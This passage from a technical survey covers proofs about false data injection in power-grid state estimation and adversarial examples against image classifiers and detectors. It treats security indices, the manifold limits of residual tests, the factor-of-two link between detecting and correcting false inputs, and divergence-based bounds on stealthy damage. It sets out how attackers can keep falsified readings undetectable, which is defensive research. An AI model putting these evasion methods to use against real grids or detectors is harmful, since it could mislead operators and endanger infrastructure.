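At the three-meter junction, every index is 2. With the fourth meter in place, the two meters on the first line have an index of 3 but the other two still have an index of 2, so the extra meter protects only the first line.

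Sandberg and colleagues gave an example with four nodes and five meters, whose indices are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 2. The meter with index 1 provides a critical measurement, which standard redundancy analysis would also have identified. An attacker can falsify the first meter's reading by changing only one other, although that meter looks much safer in redundancy analysis because four of the five readings contribute to the estimate of its value. They concluded that the usual measures of redundancy are unsuitable for judging security.

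They also defined a second index, βₖ, as the smallest total change in all the readings for each unit of change in reading k. In their calculations, high redundancy forced an attacker to make large changes, but often in only a few meters. An attacker who makes large changes risks detection once the nonlinear equations apply.

In *Computing Critical k-Tuples in Power Networks*, Sou, Sandberg and Johansson (2012) connected the index to the 1986 geometry by proving that αₖ is the size of the smallest critical k-tuple that contains the given meter. If Hc is zero at every meter outside a set, those meters give the same readings for states x and x + c, so losing the set would leave the state undetermined. Earlier work had mostly dealt with critical sets of up to three meters, which is sensible when the concern is accidental failure. Sou and colleagues argued that larger sets also matter when errors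 are intentional.

In *Efficient Computations of a Security Index for False Data Attacks* (2012), Hendrickx, Johansson and colleagues proved that calculating the index is NP-hard in general. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. If every line and node has a meter, however, the problem reduces to splitting a network in two by removing links with the smallest total weight, which fast exact methods can do. Operators can then use the indices to decide which meters to protect first, for instance by encrypting their data.

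### The AC model

In the AC model, the readings follow z = h(x) + e and no single matrix H describes every state. Liang, Sankar and Kosut (2015), in *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack*, define an attack as unobservable if, without noise, every reading that reaches the estimator equals h(x + c) for some nonzero c. With noise, the altered readings are

z = h(x + c) + e,

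which again are what honest meters would report in state x + c. The residual may now differ slightly from the original one, because the curve of h is different at the new state. But it is no larger than honest readings from that state would produce, so the test has no reason to raise an alarm.

In the AC model, unlike the DC model, the attacker also needs to know the current state x, because the required change in the readings, h(x + c) − h(x), depends on it. Liang and colleagues note that the attacker must leave unchanged any state variable that affects an untouched reading.

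False data that are consistent in the DC model are only approximately consistent in the AC model. The real power on a line is proportional to the sine of the angle difference between its ends, whereas the DC model uses the angle difference itself. This makes the DC value about 0.2 per cent too high at a difference of 0.1 radians and about 4 per cent too high at 0.5 radians. False data based on the DC model also ignore reactive power. According to Liang and colleagues, an AC estimator detects such data when c is too large.

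The largest alteration that can pass undetected depends on the software. In *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010) point out that the iterative calculation must also converge on the false data, since a failed estimate would alert the staff. They expected this requirement and changes in the grid's operating condition to hinder the attacker, but surprisingly large alterations passed in their tests on control-room software.

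### A limit on all tests of consistency

Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, argue that the weakness comes from the measurement manifold and not from any particular detector. The chi-squared test examines J(x̂), the squared distance from the readings to the nearest point on the manifold, with each reading divided by its meter's standard deviation. Readings far from the manifold set off the alarm, but an attacker who moves the readings along the manifold leaves the distance unchanged, however far they move.

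They define the limit in terms of probability. Suppose the operator accepts a false-alarm rate α, so that normal readings pass with probability 1 − α. False readings count as undetected if they also fall within the threshold distance of the manifold with probability at least 1 − α. At a rate of 5 per cent, false readings would cause an alarm at most one time in twenty, no more often than normal data.

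This definition does not refer to how the attacker produced the readings. Knowledge of the network may help an attacker stay close to the manifold, but the detector responds only to the readings' distance from it. Xiao and Weng apply the same reasoning to learned detectors that compress and reconstruct a set of readings, then raise an alarm if the reconstruction is poor. These detectors also measure distance from a manifold, but one learned from past data. In one of their simulations, the chi-squared test missed 95.1 per cent of the false readings and a learned detector missed 96.9 per cent. They suggest that the learned detector did worse because it made no explicit use of the physical model.

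The argument comes close to restating what a residual measures, and for the DC model it adds little to the 2009 theorem. Its practical value is in showing that a better threshold or a more accurate model of normal readings cannot solve the problem if the detector still checks only whether the readings are consistent with one another. The argument does not cover detectors that compare successive sets of readings, which Xiao and Weng leave aside, or detectors that use knowledge of which states are likely.

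### Correct inference and misclassification

The estimator's inference in these proofs is sound. If the readings are 70, 40 and 110, and the meters have not been tampered with and have errors with a standard deviation of 2, flows of 70 and 40 are the best explanation. Those flows make the readings about 70 billion times more likely than the true flows of 60 and 40 do. An engineer working by hand would reach the same conclusion, because the altered readings no longer contain the information that the first line carries 60.

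The adversarial images that AlexNet labelled "ostrich" still contain the information needed to label them correctly, since a person can see what the original pictures showed. A better classifier could therefore label them correctly in principle, but no estimator could recover the true flow from the three altered readings alone.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) makes this difference precise for alterations that stay on the data manifold, the set of images that could really occur. An altered image x′ with original label y counts as an adversarial example only if y is still the most probable label for x′ under the true distribution of the data and the classifier gives a different label. If someone changes a handwritten "5" so much that it becomes a "6", a classifier that answers "6" is right, so the image is not an adversarial example.

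By this standard, consistent false data resemble the excluded case. The attacker has turned the readings of one state into genuine-looking readings of another, and the estimator reports the state that fits them. The comparison changes if the control centre has other evidence, such as a forecast that makes a flow of 70 extremely unlikely at that hour. The true state may then be the more probable explanation of the altered readings, and an estimator that ignores the forecast makes an avoidable error.

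### Do adversarial examples leave the data manifold?

Consistent false data stay on the measurement manifold by definition. Nobody has equations for the set of all natural images, so whether adversarial images stay on the data manifold is a harder, empirical question. Many researchers think they leave it. A classifier learns from images on the manifold and may behave arbitrarily elsewhere.

Stutz and colleagues tested this view on an artificial data set whose manifold they knew exactly. It consisted of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, which they shifted, stretched, sheared and rotated. They made ordinary adversarial examples and, for each one, searched for the nearest point on the manifold. This was almost always the original image, so the alterations led away from the manifold at nearly a right angle. They found the same pattern for handwritten characters, where they had to approximate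 the manifold from neighbouring images.

An attack on a state estimator is least effective when it changes the readings at a right angle to the manifold. Least squares also finds the nearest point on a manifold, so it removes such a change from the estimate and leaves all of it in the residual. The readings of 63, 43 and 97 in the previous section were altered in this way. If someone knew the manifold of natural images as well as engineers know the equations of a grid, a residual test could catch most ordinary adversarial examples of the kind that Stutz and colleagues studied.

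Later research has found departures from the manifold in other settings. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) reviews several earlier papers that reached this conclusion and notes that their experiments used synthetic data and small image collections. *GeoDetect* (2026) studies models that link images with text and represent each image as a list of numbers, called an embedding. In an experiment with CLIP, one such model, adversarial alterations moved the embeddings in directions in which those of clean images hardly vary. This result concerns a manifold of embeddings inside the model, so it does not directly show where the altered images lie among natural ones.

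Adversarial examples also exist on the manifold. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) describes a search that found them in an artificial task whose data lie on spheres. The search moved a point but kept its distance from the centre, so the point stayed on its sphere and in its class. Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold examples for letters, clothing and faces, though these were harder to find than ordinary ones. The alterations looked like meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of an "8" or the collar of a pullover.

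Stutz and colleagues regard these on-manifold failures as generalization errors, meaning mistakes on realistic inputs that the training data did not cover well. More training images made them rarer but did little against ordinary adversarial examples. A state estimator has no corresponding remedy, because consistent false data leave the residual unchanged even when the measurement model is perfect.

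*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) disputes the view that adversarial examples work because they leave the manifold. In its experiments, approximately on-manifold examples fooled classifiers more often than off-manifold ones. This fits poorly with the difficulty Stutz and colleagues reported. Both groups had to approximate the manifold for real images, and Stutz and colleagues admit that some of their on-manifold images were not strictly on it. There is evidence that both kinds of example exist, but it does not settle which is more dangerous for natural images.

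In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all images that a neural network assigns to a class with more than 90 per cent confidence, including images that look like noise to people. For small colour pictures with 3,072 pixel values, they estimated that this set has about 3,060 dimensions, whereas natural pictures of one class have roughly 20. The set therefore fills nearly the whole space, so almost any picture is close to one that the network would confidently call a cat. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets tended to have higher robust accuracy.

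The residual test is much more selective. In the 300-node network, it accepts only readings close to the 299-dimensional measurement manifold. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a low dimension is necessary for robustness to small changes in images, but they do not claim that it is sufficient. In the power grid, it would not be sufficient against an attacker who can make large changes, because the 299 dimensions are the directions in which the grid's state can really vary, and the estimator has to accept movement in all of them.

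## Proofs that link detecting false inputs to correcting them

The proofs discussed so far concern detecting false readings. During an attack, a control room would also want to recover the true state, by correcting the false readings or identifying which ones to ignore. Control theorists and machine learning researchers have separately proved that correction works only against attacks up to half as large as those that detection can handle. Control theorists measure an attack's size by the number of falsified sensors, while machine learning researchers use the distance between the original input and the altered one. Error-correcting codes have long been known to have a similar limit.

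### Errors in a code

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can detect and correct transmission errors. A simple code sends every binary digit three times, so the only valid codewords are 000 and 111. If one or two digits flip, the result is not a codeword and the receiver knows there was an error. A receiver who assumes that at most one digit flipped can also correct the error, for example by reading 010 as 000. But this correction is wrong if the sender sent 111 and two digits flipped. The code can therefore detect up to two errors but reliably correct only one.

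Let d be the smallest number of positions in which two codewords differ. Fewer than d errors cannot turn one codeword into another, so the code detects up to d − 1 errors. To correct errors, the receiver picks the codeword closest to what arrived, which is called minimum distance decoding. This works if there are fewer than d/2 errors, because the original codeword is then closer than any other. So a code that detects up to a given number of errors can correct up to half as many, rounded down.

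The noise-free meter readings Hx are the codewords of a code of this kind, with real numbers in place of binary digits. The readings for states x and x + c differ wherever Hc is nonzero, so d is the smallest number of nonzero entries in Hc over all nonzero c. d is also the lowest security index of any meter in the network.

For the junction with three meters, d is 2. The control room can detect one false reading but can't correct it, which is why the readings 70, 40 and 100 left all three meters under suspicion. If engineers duplicate each meter, d rises to 4, and the control room can detect up to three false readings and correct one. Suppose the true flows are 60 and 40 and one of the six meters is false, so the readings are 70 and 60 on the first line, 40 and 40 on the second, and 100 and 100 on the joint line. Flows of 60 and 40 contradict one reading, and any other flows contradict at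 least three. If both meters on the first line read 70, flows of 60 and 40, 70 and 40, or 70 and 30 would each contradict two readings, so the control room can detect the attack but can't correct it.

Now suppose the attacker also changes one meter on the joint line to 110. No flows fit all six readings, so the attack is still detectable. But flows of 70 and 40 fit all but one reading. A control room that routinely corrected single errors would accept these false flows and discard the only correct reading that conflicts with them. To be sure of detecting three false readings, it has to stop correcting errors.

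Adding a single meter on the first line, as in the earlier example, leaves d at 2. The coding guarantee has to hold whichever meter the attacker chooses, so it doesn't cover the correction of even one error, although the control room could correct an error on the first line.

### Correcting false readings over time

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, applied this reasoning to systems that change over time. In their basic model, the state and the readings at step t follow

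x(t+1) = Ax(t) and z(t) = Hx(t) + e(t),

where the matrix A describes how the state changes from one step to the next. The attacker controls at most q sensors, the same ones throughout, and can make them report any values. The operator knows A and H but not which sensors are false. There is no noise.

They proved that an operator can always recover the state from T successive sets of readings if and only if, for every nonzero c, more than 2q sensors have a nonzero entry in at least one of

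Hc, HAc, …, HAᵀ⁻¹c

Here the superscript T is the number of steps. Any difference c between two initial states must therefore show up at more than 2q sensors over the T steps.

The condition is necessary. If some initial state c produces nonzero readings at 2q sensors or fewer, those sensors can be split into two groups of at most q each. In one scenario, the system starts in state c and an attacker makes the first group read zero. In the other, the system starts in state zero and an attacker makes the second group report what it would read for c. Both scenarios produce the same readings at every sensor, so no procedure can tell whether the system started in state c or state zero.

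The condition is also sufficient. If two different initial states could produce the same readings with at most q false sensors each, every sensor whose true readings differ between the two states would have to be false in at least one case. There could be at most 2q such sensors, which the condition rules out. For a single set of readings (T = 1), this is exactly the condition for a code over the real numbers to correct q errors.

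Taking readings over several steps helps correct false data when the system carries information from one sensor to another. Suppose five quantities each have their own sensor, and at every step each value moves on to the next sensor in a circle. In a single set of readings, even one false reading is undetectable, because no other sensor measures the same quantity. After five steps, every value has passed every sensor, and the errors from any two false sensors can be corrected. If the five quantities instead halve at each step without affecting one another, even one false sensor's errors remain uncorrectable, however many steps are observed.

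With p sensors, the number of correctable errors is always less than p/2. Fawzi and colleagues proved that for almost all pairs of matrices A and H, this number reaches the largest whole number below p/2 after n steps, and that more steps do not increase it. "Almost all" means that a pair whose entries were drawn at random from a continuous range would have zero probability of being an exception. A power grid has a fixed structure, so its matrices can easily be an exception.

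The test case used by Fawzi and colleagues is an exception. For this standard 14-node network with 35 sensors, the general result would suggest 17 correctable errors. Of the sensors, 34 measure power and one measures the rotor angle of a generator. Power flows depend only on differences between angles, so if every angle shifts by the same amount, only the angle sensor detects it. By the theorem, the guaranteed number of correctable errors is therefore zero. Fawzi and colleagues did not allow attacks on this sensor in their simulations because they would have made the state impossible to recover.

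They also proved that if some feedback law can drive the state to zero fast enough, whatever q false sensors report, then q errors can be corrected and the state recovered. Fast enough here means faster than any part of the state would decay without control. Otherwise a system that settles by itself would count as controlled even if the sensor readings were useless.

### Attacks that remain undetectable over time

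*Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2011) had already derived the factor of two without coding theory. In its terms, an attack is undetectable if the grid could produce the same readings in normal operation, and unidentifiable if a different attack on no more components could produce the same readings. Because the model is linear, the difference between two such attacks is itself an undetectable attack. An unidentifiable attack on k components therefore exists exactly when there is an undetectable attack on at most 2k components.

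Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, extended the result to systems such as water networks. Their attacker can interfere with both the physical process and the readings, so they treat the theorem about false sensors as a special case of their own theorem.

They compared static detectors, which test each set of readings separately, with dynamic detectors, which track the readings continuously and use a model of how the generators respond. In the 14-node network, an attacker who falsifies four well-chosen readings can escape a static detector. Because guaranteed correction of a given number of false readings requires the ability to detect twice as many, a control room could be sure of correcting at most one from a single snapshot. With a dynamic detector and one trustworthy angle reading, any falsification of the other readings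 is detectable, however many the attacker controls. The generators influence one another, so the operator can determine the whole state from the history of one angle and then calculate what every other meter should read.

This result assumes that the readings contain no noise and that the operator knows the exact dynamic model and every change in generation and demand. In practice demand changes constantly, and an unrecorded change would look like an attack. In 2011 Pasqualetti and colleagues argued that phasor measurement units, faster communications and better ways of estimating a grid's parameters were making dynamic detectors feasible. But their example shows what is possible in principle and does not measure how well such a detector would work in a real control room.

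Some attacks escape even a perfect dynamic detector. Suppose the state follows dx/dt = Ax when nobody interferes. An undetectable attack on k components exists exactly when some number s, which may be complex, and some nonzero vector x satisfy

‖(sI − A)x‖₀ + ‖Hx‖₀ = k.

The vector x describes a pattern of motion that grows, decays or oscillates at a rate given by s. The first term counts the places where the attacker must push the system to sustain this motion, and the second counts the sensors that the attacker must falsify to hide it. If the attacker can only falsify readings, the first term must be zero, and x must be a natural motion of the system. In a static test, by contrast, false readings can imitate any state at any moment.

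Physical interference can be undetectable even when no readings are false. In a six-node network with three generators, Pasqualetti and colleagues simulated unmeasured power changes at two nodes that made the second and third generators unstable. The detector measured only the angle and frequency of the first generator, which stayed normal. When it measured the voltage angle at another node instead of the generator's frequency, it could miss only signals that die away on their own, and only if the initial state was unknown.

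They also considered detectors that inject test signals into the system. These can reveal a replay attack, but they are no better than passive detectors against an attacker who knows the model, because the effects of the test signal and the attack simply add in a linear system.

### Finding the false sensors

Fawzi and colleagues established when correction is possible and also proved that if any method can correct q errors, then finding the state that disagrees with the fewest sensors can too. For a single set of readings, this means minimizing ‖z − Hx‖₀, the number of nonzero entries in the residual. But the problem is NP-hard in general, and even calculating how many errors a system can correct may require checking 2ᵖ matrices for p sensors, or about 34 billion for 35 sensors.

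Fawzi and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao published in 2005 for codes over the real numbers. It minimizes ‖z − Hx‖₁, the sum of the absolute residuals, which a computer can do efficiently. This is called sparse recovery because it relies on most errors being zero. In the junction with duplicated meters, where one meter falsely reads 70, the method recovers flows of exactly 60 and 40, while least squares gives 63.3 and 38.3.

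The faster method needs a stronger condition. For every nonzero c and every choice of q sensors, the absolute values of Hc at those sensors must add up to less than half the total over all sensors. A c that has a large effect at a few sensors can violate this condition even if it also has small effects at many others.

Fawzi and colleagues simulated the 14-node network using a version of the method for successive readings, which they allowed up to ten steps. They ran 200 trials for each number of attacked sensors. The method recovered the state in every trial with up to four false sensors, and in more than 90 per cent of trials with up to 12. These figures are weak evidence of how the method would perform against a skilled attacker, because the simulation chose the attacked sensors at random instead of looking for the most damaging combination. The same caution applies to their test on a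 randomly generated system with 20 sensors, where the method recovered every state with up to five false sensors, although nine would typically be correctable in theory.

Real meters are also noisy, so the residuals of honest meters are not exactly zero. Xu, Wang and Tang (2011), in *On State Estimation with Bad Data Detection*, separated the noise v from a few gross errors by solving

min ‖z − Hx − v‖₁ subject to ‖v‖₂ ≤ δ,

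where δ limits the total noise and the minimum is over both x and v. Under suitable conditions on H, they proved that the error in the estimated state is at most a constant times δ. The constant depends on H and on how many gross errors there are, but not on their size. An attacker therefore gains nothing by making a few false readings more extreme, whereas under least squares the estimate moves further as the error grows.

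Xu and colleagues calculated the constant for random matrices, so their numerical guarantees do not carry over to a grid. They tested the method on a 30-node network using the full AC equations, with 59 state variables and 100 readings. At each step of the usual iteration, they solved a slightly different form of the problem above instead of least squares. When readings contained both noise and gross errors, balancing absolute and squared residuals gave better estimates than heavily favouring either. Here too, the errors did not come from an attacker trying to exploit the method's weaknesses.

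*On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (Mao, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) proves that exact recovery of the state is NP-hard. The proof uses systems whose state never changes, so even the static problem is hard in general. The paper also identifies a large class of easy cases. The eigenvalues of A describe the separate patterns in which a state can grow, decay or oscillate. If at least 2s + 1 sensors can observe each eigenvalue and at most s sensors send false data, then most of the sensors that observe any given pattern are correct, and an operator can recover the state in polynomial time.

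This condition is easy to check but stricter than necessary for some systems. Checking the exact condition is coNP-complete, so researchers don't expect to find an efficient method that works for every system. But Mao and colleagues proved that the two conditions are equivalent when each eigenvalue has only one independent eigenvector, so in these systems recovery is efficient whenever it is possible.

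None of these methods helps against the consistent attacks of the 2009 theorem, because every reading then fits the false state. Correction can fail even when the attacker controls only half of the meters at which the true and false states would produce different readings.

### From detecting adversarial examples to classifying them

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves a similar relationship for classifiers. Researchers had found it very difficult to build classifiers that label altered images correctly, and many turned instead to rejecting altered images, which looked easier.

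In Tramèr's paper, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε on a genuine input x if it labels x correctly and, for every other input within distance ε of x, either gives the same label or rejects. If it were allowed to reject x too, a detector that rejected everything would count as robust.

Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that never rejects an input. The classifier first runs the detector on a possibly altered input x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier returns the label of x̂. Otherwise, it searches all inputs within distance ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. If it finds none, it guesses.

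This classifier is robust at distance ε/2. Suppose x̂ is within ε/2 of the genuine input x. The search must succeed, because x is within range and the detector accepts it. Any input x′ it finds is within ε/2 of x̂, and so within ε of x. The detector gives no wrong labels at that distance, so the label of x′ is correct. The classifier therefore fails only on inputs where the detector was not robust, and its robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as the detector's at ε.

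A one-dimensional example shows the parallel with error-correcting codes. Suppose every genuine input has the value 0 in one class and 10 in the other. A detector that accepts only these two values catches every alteration smaller than 10. A classifier that picks the nearer value is right for every alteration smaller than 5.

The converse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2, Tramèr's detector labels an input with that classifier, searches within ε/2 for another input that the classifier labels differently, and rejects the original input if it finds one. If the detector accepted an altered input within ε of x and gave it the wrong label, the classifier would have to give the same wrong label to the point halfway between the altered input and x. That point is within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is robust, so this cannot happen. However, the detector may reject some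 genuine inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

Both constructions are impractical because they must search a whole region around an image, and a neural network's output varies too irregularly for any known method to do this reliably. Neither construction needs more training data, however, because each uses the existing detector or classifier unchanged. Tramèr therefore uses the theorem mainly to judge whether a claim about a detector is plausible.

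### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 detectors from papers published between 2017 and 2021. For each one, he calculated the robust accuracy that its reported results implied at distance ε and compared it with the best robust accuracy that any known classifier achieved at ε/2. Where a paper reported only error rates, he added the share of genuine inputs rejected, the share of altered inputs missed and the ordinary error rate. This sum can count the same input more than once, so using it tends to understate the robust accuracy that a paper claimed.

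For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time. One of these detectors, by Miller and colleagues, reportedly had a robust accuracy of at least 75 per cent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, at an ℓ₂ distance of 2.9. By the theorem, this implies that a classifier exists with 75 per cent robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, but the best classifier known at the time reached only 30 per cent.

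Some of the other gaps among the 12 were much smaller. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) described a detector that adds an extra output class for altered inputs. Its results on handwritten digits implied that a classifier could reach 98 per cent robust accuracy, while the best known reached 94 per cent. For one ImageNet detector, the figures were 7 and 5 per cent.

The results that Raghuram and colleagues reported on handwritten digits at a distance of 8.9 were impossible, because that distance is greater than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to change an image that much could replace a typical image with a genuine picture of another digit, and no detector could catch the swap.

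Tramèr blamed most of the excessive claims on weak testing. Most of the papers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that were not tailored to them, and researchers later broke many of the detectors with tailored attacks. The theorem gives reviewers a reason to ask why a paper that implies a breakthrough in classification does not mention it. It cannot prove that the paper's claim is false, since the detector might really be such a breakthrough.

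Results for detectors and classifiers with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. One certified detector had a robust accuracy of 37 per cent on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 8/255 in the maximum norm, and a certified classifier reached 39 per cent at half that distance. For detection at 16/255 and classification at 8/255, the figures were 32 and 33 per cent. This agreement is suggestive, but the theorem does not require it. Unlimited computing power would make certification easier, so it would not be surprising if an inefficient classifier had much better guarantees.

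### Whether computing power can replace data

The check of the 14 detectors assumes that unlimited computing power does not make robust classification easy. This assumption is needed because the theorem guarantees only an inefficient classifier, while the classifiers in the comparison were all efficient. If the assumption is false, a good detector would not imply a remarkable advance in robust classification.

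Tramèr acknowledged that nobody knew whether more computing power would make classifiers more robust, but thought the evidence suggested it would not. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that in one artificial task, robust classification needs more training data than ordinary classification, however much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained on altered images could reach 100 per cent robust accuracy on the training images, so their difficulty was with new images, not computing power.

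*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs a task in which a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can withstand attacks that defeat any fixed model trained with the same resources. This is relevant because Tramèr's classifier also does its extra computation after seeing the input. But the proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and concerns an artificial generative task, where one input can have many valid answers. The result weakens the general argument that computation cannot provide robustness, but it is not evidence that the 12 claims about image detectors were right.

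### How far the parallel goes

Fawzi and colleagues measure an attack by the number of sensors it corrupts, whereas Tramèr's main examples limit the size of the change. But Tramèr's proof that detectors yield classifiers works for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning a direct route is never longer than a detour. The number of altered readings satisfies it, so the proof would also cover a learned detector in a power grid where the attacker can change only a limited number of meters.

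The argument fails for adversarial patches, which are stickers or printed patterns that cover part of an image. Researchers usually measure a patch by its area, which violates the triangle inequality. Two patches in opposite corners can each have a small area, but a single patch covering both would fill most of the image.

In the grid, the factor of two arises because the operator does not know which meters are false. If the operator knows which meters an attacker can reach, detection and correction become equally hard. If the remaining meters determine the state, the operator can ignore the exposed ones. If they do not, an attacker can falsify the exposed readings while keeping all the measurements consistent. Knowing which meters are safe can therefore help more than adding meters that an attacker could also reach.

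The theorems also require different kinds of knowledge. Engineers can in principle calculate the number of correctable errors from A and H before any attack takes place. Tramèr's theorem gives no such number, because nobody has equations for the images in each class. It only establishes what would follow if a detector were as good as claimed. The goal of correction also differs, since an operator has to recover the exact state, whereas a classifier needs only the right label and can mistake one picture of a cat for another without harm.

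Both kinds of correction generally require a lot of computation. For linear systems, however, minimizing absolute residuals is a fast substitute that provably works under known conditions. Tramèr thought it implausible that his construction could be made efficient, at least with minimum distance decoding.

Tramèr described the reduction as, to his knowledge, the first between different approaches to robust machine learning. Earlier results in control theory do not contradict this, because they relate detection to correction for sensors, not trained models. He credits a colleague with pointing out the link to minimum distance decoding and cites no work on control systems or power grids. Fawzi and colleagues wrote in 2012, before the first papers on adversarial examples in neural networks, and took their coding theory from Candès and Tao. The results are therefore similar because both draw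 on coding theory, not because one field borrowed from the other. Gluch and colleagues cite Tramèr alongside other machine learning research on detection. These papers alone don't show whether anyone has since connected his theorem with the one for sensors.

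## Proofs about noise: statistical detection and the cost of robustness

Many exact results assume noiseless readings, so a single contradiction exposes an attack. With noisy meters, the defender must rely on statistical tests, and small false changes can pass as noise for a while. If they persist, the evidence against them accumulates.

### Measuring detectability

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how fast this evidence accumulates. Let q be the probability density of the data in normal operation and p the density under attack. The divergence is

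D(p‖q) = ∫ p(z) log(p(z)/q(z)) dz.

For any data z, the ratio p(z)/q(z) is how many times more likely the data are under attack than in normal operation. The divergence D is the average logarithm of this ratio during an attack. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and then no test can do better than guessing. If they differ, suppose the defender collects n independent sets of readings and requires a fixed probability of catching the attack, such as 95 per cent. The false-alarm probability of the best test then shrinks roughly like e⁻ⁿᴰ, by the Chernoff–Stein lemma.

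At the junction with three meters, the first reading plus the second minus the third should be zero whatever the flows are. If each meter has a standard deviation of 2, this sum has a variance of 12. Adding 10 to the first reading shifts the sum by 10, and the divergence is 10²/(2 × 12), or 4.2. Adding 1 gives a divergence of 0.042, so the defender needs a hundred times as many readings to gather the same evidence. If the attacker adds equal amounts to the first and third readings, the sum does not change and the divergence is zero, as the 2009 theorem implies.

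The zero divergence holds only if the defender knows nothing about the flows except the meter readings. Suppose a forecast puts the first flow at 60 with a standard deviation of 5. Without an attack, the difference between the estimated flow and the forecast then has a variance of about 28, and a consistent alteration that raises the estimate by 10 has a divergence of 1.8. The divergence depends on how much the defender knows about normal operation, not on which test the defender runs.

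### The trade-off between damage and detection

Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, used the divergence to bound the damage that a hidden attacker can do. In their setup, a controller sends commands to a physical process over a network, and the attacker replaces the commands but does not tamper with the sensors. The controller tracks the process with a Kalman filter, which predicts the next readings from a model of the process and corrects its estimate of the state when the actual readings arrive. All noise is normally distributed, and the attacker knows the model and the genuine commands.

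Most earlier work had asked whether an attack passes one particular test. Bai and colleagues allowed the controller any test. They call an attack strictly stealthy if no test can beat a random guess, which they proved happens exactly when the divergence is zero. For other attacks, let κ be the divergence that accumulates per time step in the long run. With m measured quantities, they proved that the attack can increase the filter's mean squared prediction error by at most

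m(g − 1), where g ≥ 1 solves g − 1 − log g = 2κ/m.

The error in each quantity is counted relative to the normal variance of the filter's residual, the gap between a reading and its prediction.

The proof starts from the fact that a larger estimation error makes the residuals larger. Of all residual sequences with a given average size, the hardest to tell from attack-free ones are independent over time and have the usual distribution, scaled up so that the variance is g times as large. Their divergence per step is (m/2)(g − 1 − log g), which gives the bound. At the same average size, an attack is easier to detect if it gives individual residuals a different distribution or makes successive residuals depend on each other.

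With one sensor and κ = 0.01, g is 1.21, so the attack can add at most 21 per cent of the normal residual variance. The best test's false-alarm probability falls roughly as e^(−0.01k) over k steps, reaching about one in 22,000 after 1,000. Reducing κ to 0.0001 makes the attack a hundred times harder to detect but reduces the possible damage only tenfold, to 2 per cent. For large κ, the bound grows in proportion to κ.

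The bound is exact for right-invertible systems, in which suitable commands could produce any sequence of outputs. The attacker needs to know the genuine commands to reach the bound, but gains nothing from also knowing the state. For other systems, Bai and colleagues constructed an attack that does some of the possible damage, but the maximum may be lower than the bound.

According to the formula, an attacker with zero divergence can do no damage, whereas the 2009 theorem shows that undetectable false data can cause an error of any size. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Bai and colleagues assume honest sensors and exclude systems with invariant zeros, the property that makes zero-dynamics attacks possible, so any false command that does damage must affect an honest reading. In the grid, the attacker falsifies the readings themselves. The formula's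 guarantee against zero-divergence attackers therefore does not carry over to a state estimator whose meters are under attack.

### Detecting a constant false error

Dong and Teixeira (2026), in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, returned to false sensor readings, with an attacker who adds a constant bias to some of the sensors. With normally distributed noise, the bias moves the average residual from zero to some vector r̄ but leaves its covariance matrix Σ unchanged. The divergence at one moment is then

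D = ½ r̄ᵀΣ⁻¹r̄.

For a given amount of damage, the attacker chooses the bias with the smallest divergence. The gain determines how strongly the filter corrects its estimate after each reading, and the defender chooses it to make this smallest divergence as large as possible.

Dong and Teixeira proved that the Kalman filter's gain is the best one for detecting an attack at the moment it begins, whichever sensors the attacker controls. The filter's prediction still comes from readings taken before the attack, so the whole bias appears in the residual. Even false readings that agree with one another would stand out if they appeared suddenly. Afterwards the filter starts to follow the false readings and the residual may shrink, so other gains can do better. Finding the best gain for detection one step later or in the long run is hard, so the paper uses approximations.

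The test case was a simulated heating system with six rooms and five sensors, three of them compromised. All detectors had a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent. The worst-case bias pushed the Kalman filter's residual over the threshold only briefly, whereas a random bias that did as much damage kept it there. The new detectors continued to signal an alarm under the worst-case biases designed against them. When four sensors were compromised and the bias grew slowly, the Kalman filter took 43.7 time steps on average to raise an alarm, and the detector designed for the long run took 25.0. A neural network trained to predict normal readings detected this slow attack much less reliably than the new detectors.

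This sensitivity leads to more false alarms when the model is wrong. With errors of 20 per cent in the system matrices, the false alarm rate rose to 4.0 per cent for the Kalman filter and 8.0 per cent for the long-run detector. In a power grid, where the configuration changes often, these extra false alarms could matter more than the gain in speed. Some systems also contain integrators, components that accumulate their input over time. In these systems, a bias can stop affecting the residual while the damage continues, so only early detection helps.

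### Illusory attacks on learned agents

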